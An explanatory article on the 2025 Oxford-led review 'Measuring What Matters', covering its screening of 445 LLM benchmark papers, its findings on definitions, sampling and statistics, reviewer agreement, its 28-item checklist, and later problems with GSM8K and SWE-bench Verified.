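# "Measuring What Matters": the 2025 Oxford-led review of construct validity in LLM benchmarks, and its reception

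## What is construct validity, and how did the review look for it?

A benchmark for large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is a task and a metric for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use the scores to compare models and as evidence of an ability or trait, such as reasoning or harmlessness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 papers that introduce such benchmarks and asked how well the tests support those interpretations. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness in how its authors defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers or argued for their conclusions. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

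The review has 42 authors at 14 institutions, including Stanford, Yale, EPFL in Switzerland and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Bean and colleagues published it in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, had announced the results on 4 November in a press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). Lead author Andrew Bean is a doctoral student at the institute, and senior authors Adam Mahdi and Luc Rocher are associate professors there. The project came out of Mahdi's Reasoning with Machines Lab, which works on the science of evaluating language models, AI safety and how people and models interact, according to the institute's *Dr Adam Mahdi* page.

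### Construct validity

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing. Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have no certain standard to check test scores against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out how to validate tests in that situation. They used the term "construct" for what Bean and colleagues call the phenomenon.

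Some tests don't need construct validity. An employer may not care whether a job applicant can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something he does care about. He only needs to check that the two correlate. Cronbach and Meehl wanted construct validation for harder cases, where no external criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being measured.

Their worked example starts with a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator then finds that scores on X also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45), with the loss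 of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). They hardly correlate at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition a poor explanation. The case for anxiety rests on all these results together, including the near-absence of the last two correlations, and not on any single figure.

With benchmarks, the trouble starts at the same point. That a model answered 90% of a set of exam questions correctly is a plain report. That it has a doctor's expertise is an interpretation, and the Oxford Internet Institute used this very leap as an example of an unsupported claim, since passing an exam is only a small part of what doctors do. Suppose, then, that a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and that its makers offer it as a measure of clinical skill. Bean and colleagues distinguish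 several kinds of validity that bear on the claim:

- *Face validity*: on its surface, the test looks like a reasonable test of the phenomenon. Questions about diagnosis and treatment pass easily.
- *Content validity*: the items cover every important part of the phenomenon. Written questions leave out examining a patient.
- *Ecological validity*: the test resembles the setting in which people would use the model. Patients do not arrive with a tidy summary and a list of possible answers.
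- *Predictive validity*: scores forecast later performance, so that models with higher marks go on to make fewer mistakes in a clinic.
- *Convergent validity*: scores agree with other measures of the same phenomenon, such as senior doctors' ratings of the model's advice.
- *Discriminant validity*: scores do not simply follow measures of something else. If the ranking of models on the exam matched their ranking on a general trivia quiz, the exam might be measuring recall.

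A benchmark can do well on some of these and badly on others. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) checked popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and reported significant gaps. A benchmark can also reproduce the same score every time while covering too little of what it is meant to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, points out.

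### Earlier critiques

Researchers had been raising the problem for some years. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examined ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. The field had come to treat both as measures of general progress, though neither had a systematic basis for that role. GLUE's makers gathered 30 proposed tasks in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them mainly on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues concluded that no dataset can represent general ability, that making a dataset bigger does not help, and that benchmarks should keep to concrete tasks in a stated context.

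Deborah Raji is also an author of the 2025 review, which builds on the 2021 paper's definition of a benchmark. Bean and colleagues changed that definition from a dataset that represents a task to a task that represents a phenomenon, partly to include tests of abstract abilities. They advise on how to build such tests well, whereas Raji and colleagues had recommended in 2021 that the field use other methods for broad abilities, such as audits and error analysis.

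*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices in design, code, documentation and maintenance. At least two authors rated each benchmark and then agreed on a score. The developers of 14 benchmarks had neither run the same model several times nor reported the statistical significance or uncertainty of their results. The developers of 17 had supplied no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published figures. Reuel and colleagues did not judge construct validity, which they thought would need in-depth analysis by experts in each benchmark's field.

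*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these surveys. It came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though the researchers wrote in their own name and not the Commission's. They gathered about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the complaints under nine headings, one of which is weak construct validity. They cite, for example, a close analysis of four benchmarks for fairness in language models, whose makers had left terms such as "stereotype" undefined. Eriksson and colleagues wrote partly for policymakers, because benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models count as posing a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. But they collected criticism and by default left out papers that propose new benchmarks, which are the papers Bean and colleagues set out to read.

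### Search and screening

Eriksson and colleagues found their studies by starting from well-known papers and following the citations. Bean and colleagues instead started with a fixed pool of all 46,114 papers in the proceedings of three leading machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) from 2018 to 2024 and three leading natural language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) from 2020 to 2024. The language processing proceedings start later because abstracts for earlier years were not available. Bean and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts for the word "benchmark" together with either "LLM" or "language model".

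That left 2,189 papers, many of which merely reported scores on other people's benchmarks. To qualify for the review, a paper had to meet four criteria:

- It concerned what language models can do, as opposed to technical matters such as their speed or energy use.
- It introduced an empirical benchmark and reported how models performed on it, which ruled out opinion pieces, reviews and policy frameworks.
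- The benchmark suited models that work with text and images, and did not require audio or video.
- The benchmark was new, or a substantial modification of an older one.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did the preliminary sorting. It answered questions about each paper one at a time, based on the title and abstract, and papers that failed one question did not go on to the next. The questions were narrower than the written criteria, as the table shows. Twenty-nine reviewers then applied all four criteria by hand to the remaining 522 papers, each working in their own area of expertise.

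| Step | Papers removed | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings of the six conferences | – | 46,114 |
| Keyword search | 43,925 | 2,189 |
| GPT-4o mini: does the paper create a new benchmark? | 1,251 | 938 |
| GPT-4o mini: does it stay within text and images? | 92 | 846 |
| GPT-4o mini: is the benchmark its main contribution? | 324 | 522 |
| Reading by 29 experts | 77 | 445 |

To check the automated screening, the team drew 50 of the 2,189 papers at random, sorted them by hand and compared the results with GPT-4o mini's. The model had kept ten papers, eight of which belonged in the review, a precision of 80%. It had rejected one other relevant paper, so it found eight of the nine, a recall of 89%. The imperfect precision does little harm, because the experts read every paper the model kept and could discard the irrelevant ones. Recall matters more, because the experts never saw the papers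 the model rejected.

The recall figure is also based on only nine relevant papers, of which the model kept eight, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to nearly 100%. Of the 40 papers the model rejected in the check, one should have been kept. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,667 papers it rejected in the full run should have gone to the experts. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may have missed papers systematically. Random losses on this scale would hardly change the review's percentages, but losses concentrated in one kind of benchmark could change them more, and a check of 50 papers is too small to show whether the losses were random or concentrated.

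### The codebook

For each paper, the reviewers filled in a codebook, a fixed list of questions that Bean and colleagues had derived from earlier writing on validity. It follows four steps. Benchmark developers start with a phenomenon, represent it with a task, score the task with a metric and make a claim about the phenomenon. In the medical example, the phenomenon is clinical skill, the task is answering the exam questions, the metric is the share of answers that match the key, and the claim might be that a model reasons like a physician. The review's own example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each step can fail separately. For instance, an exam scored without error is still weak evidence of clinical skill if its questions represent that skill badly.

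The reviewers checked for these kinds of validity by asking practical questions about each step in the chain. For the phenomenon, they recorded whether the paper defined it, whether researchers broadly agree on that definition, and whether it covers one ability or several. For the task, they judged whether there was any apparent reason to think it could measure the phenomenon (face validity) and whether a person would really use a model this way (ecological validity). They also noted how the paper selected its items, which bears on content validity. For the metric, they recorded the scoring method and any statistics. For the claims, they recorded whether the paper made comparisons with similar benchmarks, human performance and more realistic settings, and whether it discussed the validity of its own test.

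One reviewer answered the review's questions about each paper. A second reviewer then matched the answers to a short list of standard options so that the team could count them, and the first reviewer checked the result. Two reviewers answered the questions independently for only 46 papers, chosen at random, and their agreement was moderate.

Since the reviewers worked from the papers, the codebook mostly captures what authors reported. For one item, the reviewers were told not to look in the dataset and to count a feature only if the paper described it. They also didn't run models, or correlate scores across benchmarks the way Cronbach and Meehl's investigator did with test X. A benchmark could therefore look better or worse in the review than it was, depending on how carefully its paper was written. More direct work has since begun. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent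 and discriminant validity to the study of 56 AI benchmarks.

### What the sample leaves out

A page from Rocher's research group, also titled *Measuring what matters* (2025), describes the sample too broadly as "all 445 recent AI benchmarks in leading AI conferences". The search covered only language models, and it depended on wording. It would have missed even a test that became well known if the paper's title and abstract called it only a "dataset" or a "challenge".

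The choice of conferences left other gaps. The sample contains no benchmarks that companies keep for internal use, none released without peer review, and none that appeared only in specialised venues, such as medical or legal journals. Nearly half of the papers had at least one author from a company, but these papers cover only the tests that company researchers chose to submit to an academic conference. The third criterion excluded benchmarks for audio and video.

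The review includes no papers from after 2024. It mainly describes practice in the last few years before that cut-off, because the number of qualifying papers rose steeply each year and only 14 of the 2,189 papers from the keyword search date from 2018 or 2019.

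## What did the review find, and how reliable are its figures?

### Definitions

The benchmarks in the sample test many kinds of ability and behaviour, including reasoning (18.5% of them), writing computer code (5.7%) and alignment (8.1%), which is roughly whether a model behaves as people want it to. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers define the phenomenon they set out to measure. Of these definitions, 52.2% are widely agreed, such as those based on established categories from psychology, and 47.8% are contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Across the whole sample, this works out to about 41% of papers with a widely agreed definition, 37% with a contested one and 22% with none.

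A contested definition isn't a mistake, since no benchmark paper can settle what a term like harmlessness means, and stating a definition at least lets readers see what the score covers. The 22% of papers with no definition have a more basic problem. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a later opinion article by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, puts the share of papers without a clear definition at about half. That fits the review's finding that 78.2% give a definition only if many of the contested definitions count as unclear.

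Many phenomena also have several parts. "Agentic capabilities", for example, include recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right format. Reviewers classed 61.2% of the phenomena as composites and 36.5% as single abilities. One total score for a composite can hide which part a model failed at, but the reviewers recorded 261 benchmarks that measure the parts separately and only 46 that do not.

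### Tasks

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Partly real tasks appear in 32.3%. WebShop, for example, gives a model shopping requests collected from real people, but the shop is a mock website. Exam-style questions and other "representative" tasks appear in 36.9%, and wholly constructed tasks in 40.7%. In one constructed task, the model reads invented conversations and answers questions about what each participant believes. A benchmark can mix these types, but 28.5% use only constructed tasks.

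An artificial task may still be the right choice. One reviewer noted that RobustLR, a synthetic test of deductive reasoning, bears little resemblance to real use but makes up for it with tight control over what the test varies (internal validity). The low figure for real tasks therefore matters most for benchmarks meant to predict how a model will do in practice. The reviewer's comment appears in the team's coding data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, where a preview shows the reviewers' answers for 44 papers.

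Only a third of the benchmarks take their items from a single source. Benchmark makers wrote new items for 43.3% of the benchmarks, took items from earlier benchmarks for 42.6%, used human exams or other existing material for 38.2%, and generated items with a language model for 31.2%.

How benchmark developers choose items also matters. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, and another 27.0% combined it with other methods. Just over half (55.2%) at least partly used targeted sampling, which means mapping out the range of possible tasks and picking items from across it. Only 17.1% drew any items at random. The reviewers put one of Bean's own earlier benchmarks, LINGOLY, in the convenience-only group. Its puzzles come from Linguistics Olympiads and were written to challenge human contestants, not to cover the whole of linguistic reasoning.

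### Scores

Most benchmarks (81.3%) use exact matching to score answers, and half of those use no other method. The reviewers grouped accuracy and related measures, such as precision and recall, under exact matching on their form, so the category covers most scoring against a fixed answer key. This kind of scoring works well for multiple-choice questions but poorly for open-ended ones, because a correct answer in unexpected words can fail to match. Partial-credit scores appear in 20.9% of benchmarks, a language model acting as judge in 17.1%, and human ratings in 13.0%.

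Only 16.0% of papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions, and one gets 82% right and the other 80%. If we treat their answers as independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in favour of the second model to 10 points in favour of the first. The ranking could easily reverse with a new set of questions.

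Even the 16.0% seems generous. The labels in the Hugging Face data suggest that the review counted any paper that reported a standard deviation, which describes how much scores vary but does not by itself establish that one model is better than another. Of the 44 papers in the preview, 11 are labeled as reporting a standard deviation or a statistical test, and only two have the label for a test.

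### Claims

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) present evidence that their benchmark is valid, but the reviewers counted very different things as evidence. For BABILong, which tests reasoning over very long documents, the evidence included a study of how its scores correlate with those on existing benchmarks. For SWT-Bench, which asks models to write software tests, the reviewer recorded only a limitation, which is that all the problems are in Python.

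Comparisons are less common. About a third of papers (32.4%) give a human baseline, without which it is hard to know whether a score of 70% is impressive, and 35.2% compare their results with those on similar benchmarks.

Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% of papers make a comparison with a more realistic setting, but in their tallies, reviewers recorded an actual comparison for only 23 papers, about 5%. The rest of the 31.2% comes from 119 papers where the reviewer answered that the benchmark was already realistic. That count is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks. One benchmark in the preview, which tests whether models reply in the wrong language, is labelled both as having a "constructed" task and as being "itself realistic".

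By one count, however, benchmark authors rarely claim more than their own definitions allow. The reviewers judged the claims in 435 papers to be consistent with the scope of the definition used, and found a mismatch in only 18. The test is lenient, because an author who defines reasoning loosely can make loose claims about it and still pass. The reviewers also credited only 348 papers with an explicit definition, so at least 87 passed without one. For C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the reviewer recorded no definition yet marked the claims as consistent with one.

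### Where the paper's own figures differ

Bean and colleagues give several of these numbers in both their results and their recommendations, and the two versions do not always match.

| Subject | Results | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Contested definitions | 47.8% of the papers that give a definition | 47.8% of benchmarks |
| Reused material | 42.6% use earlier benchmarks; 38.2% use exams and other existing sources | 38.2% use earlier benchmarks or exams |
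| Convenience sampling | 12.3% use it exclusively, another 27.0% in part | 27.0% use it |
| Statistics | 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or tests | 16.0% do any statistical testing |
| The figure of 7.7% | Benchmarks that take all their items from another benchmark | Benchmarks that improve on an older version |

"Measuring What Matters" reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse earlier benchmarks, but that only about 38% reuse either benchmarks or exams. These figures cannot both be right, because the second group includes the first. If 42.6% is correct, the share that reuse either must be at least that high, and it could be as high as 81% if no paper did both. Bean and colleagues repeat the lower figure, rounded to 38%, on their project page.

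In total, 39.3% of papers used convenience sampling, including those that used no other method. The preview data fit that reading, since 18 of the 44 papers (41%) used convenience sampling, eight of them exclusively. The 37% figure for contested definitions is a share of all papers.

The review covers 445 papers, but the answers to some questions add up to more than that, in two cases to 455. The percentages also have different bases. For example, 78.2% is 348 out of 445, while 35.2% is 160 out of 454. Using one base throughout would change the figures by little more than a percentage point, much less than the uncertainty in the reviewers' judgements.

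### How often did the reviewers agree?

The main evidence on reliability comes from the 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately. They agreed 68.1% of the time on average across 30 questions, with a mean kappa of 0.524. Most of the percentages for individual questions are based on 41 papers, apparently because at least one reviewer thought the other five did not belong in the review.

Bean and colleagues used the Brennan–Prediger version of kappa:

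kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agreed, and k is the number of possible answers. Two people choosing at random among k answers would agree 1/k of the time, so the formula subtracts that amount and rescales the rest. For a yes-or-no question, k is 2 and the formula reduces to 2P − 1.

For questions that allowed several answers, the team measured the overlap between the two reviewers' answers by dividing the number of options both chose by the number that at least one chose. The agreement column in the table gives the average overlap for these questions. To calculate kappa, the team counted any overlap above 0.3 as agreement.

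| Question | Main finding | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the claims consistent with the definition? | 435 yes, 18 no | 92.7% | 0.854 |
| Is there a human baseline? | 32.4% yes | 80.5% | 0.610 |
| Where do the items come from? | 42.6% reuse earlier benchmarks | 54.2% | 0.561 |
| How does the benchmark score answers? | 81.3% use exact matching | 55.4% | 0.512 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of definitions | 48.8% | 0.317 |
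| Do the authors address validity? | 53.4% yes | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| Is there a comparison with similar benchmarks? | 35.2% yes | 61.0% | 0.220 |
| How realistic is the task? | Under 10% complete real tasks | 31.7% | 0.146 |
| How did the authors sample items? | 39.3% use convenience sampling | 37.8% | 0.122 |
| Does the paper define its phenomenon? | 78.2% yes | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| Does the paper use statistics? | 16.0% yes | Not published | Not published |

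The overall mean is higher than most of these scores because it includes easier questions, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available. The results section reports percentages from twelve questions that have a kappa, and those kappas average only 0.37.

Agreement was lowest on one of the simplest questions, whether the paper defines its phenomenon. Reviewers agreed on 22 of 41 papers, or 53.66%, so kappa is 2 × 0.5366 − 1 = 0.073, close to the 0 expected from coin tosses.

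The reviewers' agreement on 22 of 41 papers looks even worse against a more realistic baseline. If each reviewer had independently said yes 78.2% of the time, the rate in the full review, both would have said yes in 61% of cases (0.782 × 0.782) and no in 5% (0.218 × 0.218). They would therefore have agreed by chance on 66% of the papers, or 27 of the 41. With so few papers, the shortfall could also be due to chance.

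The codebook asked whether each paper "explicitly defined" its phenomenon, and reviewers evidently applied different standards. In the coding data for BABILong, the reviewer accepted as a definition a phrase about reasoning across facts spread through very long documents. For HiST-LLM, a history test, the reviewer noted that the phenomenon was the ability to answer expert-level history questions, but recorded that the paper had no definition. Both phrases do little more than describe the task.

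Agreement on the realism of tasks was also weak, at 31.7%. The published kappa implies five possible answers, so random choice would give 20%. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement. The codebook let reviewers choose more than one type of task, but the team's agreement table treats the question as having a single answer, so two reviewers whose choices partly overlapped would count as disagreeing. This cannot explain the weak agreement on sampling method (kappa 0.122), where overlapping choices counted as agreement and the reviewers still agreed on only 23 of 41 papers.

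High agreement scores can also mislead. Reviewers agreed 92.7% of the time on whether a paper's claims were consistent with its definition. But 96% of all answers were "yes", and two people answering independently at that rate would agree about 92% of the time. The kappa is high because it compares the reviewers' agreement with a 50% baseline, and it is not evidence that they could reliably spot an inconsistent claim.

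### Which findings hold up?

Bean and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate and consider the coding reliable overall. They point to very high agreement on structured, objective questions, and take the low scores on interpretive ones as a sign that those definitions need work. They acknowledge that the size of the project limited the number of reviewers per paper and made the reviews less robust. They chose Brennan–Prediger because better-known versions of kappa can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same, even if reviewers almost always agree. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the overall average doesn't show whether a particular percentage is reliable, and some of the paper's most important findings come from the interpretive questions.

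The shortage of statistics is probably real, despite the missing agreement score. Some of the reviewers' answers involved guesswork. For FETA, a dialogue benchmark, the reviewer could not tell whether a reported figure was a range or a standard deviation. Eight of the 44 papers in the preview have no label for statistics. Even so, most of the papers could have used such statistics only if reviewers missed them in about 40% of the papers where they recorded none. *BetterBench*, by Reuel and colleagues, also found weak statistical reporting, using a different sample and criteria.

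This result also supports the headline finding that nearly every paper has at least one weakness. The 84% of papers without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests already have one, however the reviewers judged their definitions. But because a single weakness is enough to count, we can learn little from the headline finding about how serious a typical paper's problems are.

The findings on human baselines and exact matching are fairly reliable, since reviewers agreed reasonably well on both and neither result is close to an even split. The finding that complete real-world tasks are scarce is also plausible, because random coding errors tend to make a rare category look more common than it is. Many more papers can be wrongly included in such a category than wrongly left out. A bias shared by the reviewers could still have made the figure too high or too low.

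The exact shares for convenience sampling and for papers that argue for their own validity are much less certain. The split between agreed, contested and missing definitions is even less certain, because it combines two questions on which the reviewers agreed only about half the time.

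## What does the checklist ask benchmark authors to do?

Bean and colleagues turned the weaknesses they found into a checklist of 28 items, grouped under eight recommendations. Bean drafted the recommendations after reading 50 of the 445 papers and the reviewers' answers for all of them, and several co-authors then revised them over five meetings. The checklist is based on expert judgement and earlier writing about measurement. The team did not test whether following it produces better benchmarks.

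### Defining and isolating the phenomenon

The checklist first recommends that benchmark authors define the phenomenon they want to measure, so that readers can tell whether a score is relevant to their intended use. The definition should be precise enough to show what would count as success, and authors should list the aspects they leave out. Where researchers disagree about a term, it can help to say what it excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. If the phenomenon has several parts, authors should score each one separately.

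The second recommendation is to measure only the phenomenon, which is difficult because most tasks also draw on other abilities. Suppose a benchmark sets logic puzzles and requires the answers in JSON, a structured data format. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles but breaks the format a fifth of the time would score about 72%, if the two kinds of failure are unrelated. An author can detect this by testing the format separately with very easy content, or by allowing another try when only the format is wrong. The author can also check whether a model knows the facts that a reasoning question relies on, and adjust the score accordingly. If a second language model extracts the final answers from long responses, the author should check its accuracy too.

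Strict formatting is sometimes part of the job. If people will use the model to pass data to other software, the definition should include producing valid JSON.

### Choosing the test items

The third recommendation is to use a representative dataset, so that broad conclusions don't rest on a skewed sample of tasks. Authors can choose items at random, or divide the possible tasks into types and draw from each. The review's example of a skewed sample is the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Language models were worse with larger numbers when Bean and colleagues were writing.

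Convenient numbers are not a fault in a benchmark that claims only to test exam mathematics, since they are a normal feature of AIME problems, which past AIME papers represent well. They become a problem when the author, or a company quoting the score, presents the score as a measure of general mathematical ability. The author can then either add problems with awkward numbers or narrow the claim.

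Authors should also check the quality of every item and include variations that would hardly affect a person but might affect a model. Bean and colleagues' opinion article gives the examples of adding digits to a number and changing unimportant details in a question.

The fourth recommendation covers reused data. An author who adapts an old benchmark inherits its flaws, has less control over the task and scoring, and risks using questions that models were already trained on. Bean and colleagues prefer new items. Authors who reuse old items should say so, describe the original benchmark's strengths and weaknesses, explain their changes, and report how models perform on both versions.

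The fifth is to prepare for contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data. Contamination can make recall look like reasoning. Authors should test for it, check whether their source material appears in common training datasets, and keep some items private. If a model does much better on the public items than on comparable private ones, the public ones were probably in its training data. Authors can also include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it.

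*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private set protects against only one. Another kind depends on how someone runs a particular evaluation, so the benchmark's author cannot rule it out at release.

### Comparing models

The sixth recommendation is to compare models statistically, so that readers do not mistake luck for a difference in ability. Authors should justify their sample size and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. If people rate the answers, authors should describe the raters and report how much they disagree, because groups differ in what they consider harmful or biased.

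Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already set out many of the statistical methods an author would need. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and calculates how much scores would vary from one draw to the next.

Suppose model A answers 82% of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 85%. The standard error of a score, which measures this chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. That gives 1.72 points for A and 1.60 for B. If the two models' answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

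√(1.72² + 1.60²) ≈ 2.3 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of B's 3-point lead, from about −1.6 to 7.6 points. Because the interval includes zero, the lead may be due to chance.

But the models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends pairing, which means subtracting A's score from B's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. The difference is zero when both models are right or both are wrong, so the width of the interval depends mainly on how many questions only one model got right. If the models' answers were independent, we would expect about 138 such questions. The table shows the same 3-point lead with fewer of them.

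| Questions only one model got right | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| About 138 (independent answers) | 2.3 points | −1.6 to 7.6 |
| 75 (45 for B, 30 for A) | 1.7 points | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 45 (30 for B, 15 for A) | 1.3 points | 0.4 to 5.6 |

In the last row the interval excludes zero, so the data now favour B. Pairing requires no extra questions, but it requires each model's result on every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for developers to publish these results routinely.

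Miller also estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, under reasonable assumptions about how scores vary. By the same formula, a 500-question benchmark would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 4.2 points. Related questions provide less information than independent ones. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this tripled the standard error.

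These corrections can change how a leaderboard looks. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reanalysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Analysing errors and justifying the test

The seventh recommendation is to analyse errors, because models can fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure. Authors should sort the wrong answers into types and count them. If most failures on a reasoning benchmark come from misread instructions, or from correct answers that the scoring program rejected, the score is poor evidence about reasoning. Failures caused by faulty reasoning support the benchmark. The full checklist, in the review's appendix, also includes running experiments or suggesting ways to raise scores. This may help model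 developers, but it adds little evidence that the test is valid.

Finally, the checklist asks authors to justify construct validity by showing why the score reflects the phenomenon they want to measure. They should explain why the benchmark matters in practice, how the task and metric follow from their definition of the phenomenon, and how the test differs from similar ones. They should also acknowledge compromises. For example, multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but models can exploit the format and people rarely use models that way. Free-text answers are more realistic but cost more to evaluate.

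### The GSM8K example

Bean and colleagues apply all eight recommendations to GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's authors did | What Bean and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described the problems as a probe of informal reasoning that also takes reading comprehension | A measure of how much each skill matters |
| Measure only that | Gave their own model a calculator | Scoring that works out the arithmetic for every model |
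| Build a representative dataset | Gave problem writers varied prompts and had people check the results | Reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge reused data | Wrote the problems from scratch | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | No precautions noted | A canary string and held-out items |
| Compare models statistically | Used a large sample and reported standard deviations over several runs | Nothing |
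| Analyse errors | No analysis | A classification of errors |
| Justify construct validity | Compared the dataset with earlier ones | A discussion of how school maths relates to logical reasoning |

"Measuring What Matters" concludes that GSM8K is "generally valid" for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions. It does not extend that conclusion to logical reasoning in general, and calls for a clearer account of what the results mean there.

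The verdict is a judgement, because the checklist has no pass mark and GSM8K does not follow two of the eight recommendations at all. It may also hold better for some models than for others. Models did significantly worse on a newly written set of similar problems, and Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably helped raise GSM8K scores over time. A high score from a model trained before the problems were public is therefore better evidence than the same score from a later model.

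### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination and faulty scoring later undermined SWE-bench Verified, a much more prominent benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and automated tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 as an improved version of an older benchmark, after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Its scores became a standard part of new model announcements.

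In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. One set of tests accepted only fixes that included a function called "get_annotation", which the task description did not mention.

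The 59.4% applies only to those difficult tasks. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, though the other 362 may also contain faults. If no model could legitimately pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and gives an earlier error estimate of 5–10%.

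OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. It then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with questions about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the evidence shows that contamination occurred but not how many points it added.

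The tests could be too lenient as well as too strict. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the original projects to review fixes that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and software engineers identified 249. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

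Bean and colleagues' checklist covers both item quality and contamination, but SWE-bench Verified shows the risk of relying on it. OpenAI could truthfully have reported in 2024 that experts had checked every item, yet engineers found many of the remaining faults only when they studied the tasks that a strong model kept failing. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for continuing disclosure, with "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

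### Using the checklist

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to use the checklist early, while they can still change the task, test items and scoring, and again when they interpret the results. They recommend publishing the completed checklist in an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped entry, so that readers can judge whether the benchmark suits their needs. People can also use the checklist to assess existing benchmarks, and the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that regulators do so before relying on a benchmark's results.

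The team does not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, partly because of cost. For example, they say confidence intervals may be too expensive to compute. This exemption is too broad, because benchmark authors can calculate a basic interval from scores they already have, and only repeated runs cost more.

Some recommendations also conflict. Splitting a 500-question benchmark into five separately scored abilities leaves only 100 questions for each, which increases the margin of error on a score of 82% from 3.4 to 7.5 points. Keeping items private reduces contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

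Completing the checklist would not show that a test is valid. None of the 28 items requires evidence that scores predict performance in real use, and an author can give a clear rationale for a task that turns out to measure something else. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes validity as "not a checklist of separate tests but a cumulative argument". Cronbach and Meehl made their case for test X this way, by combining several correlations. Some later work, such as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), takes a statistical approach to the problem.

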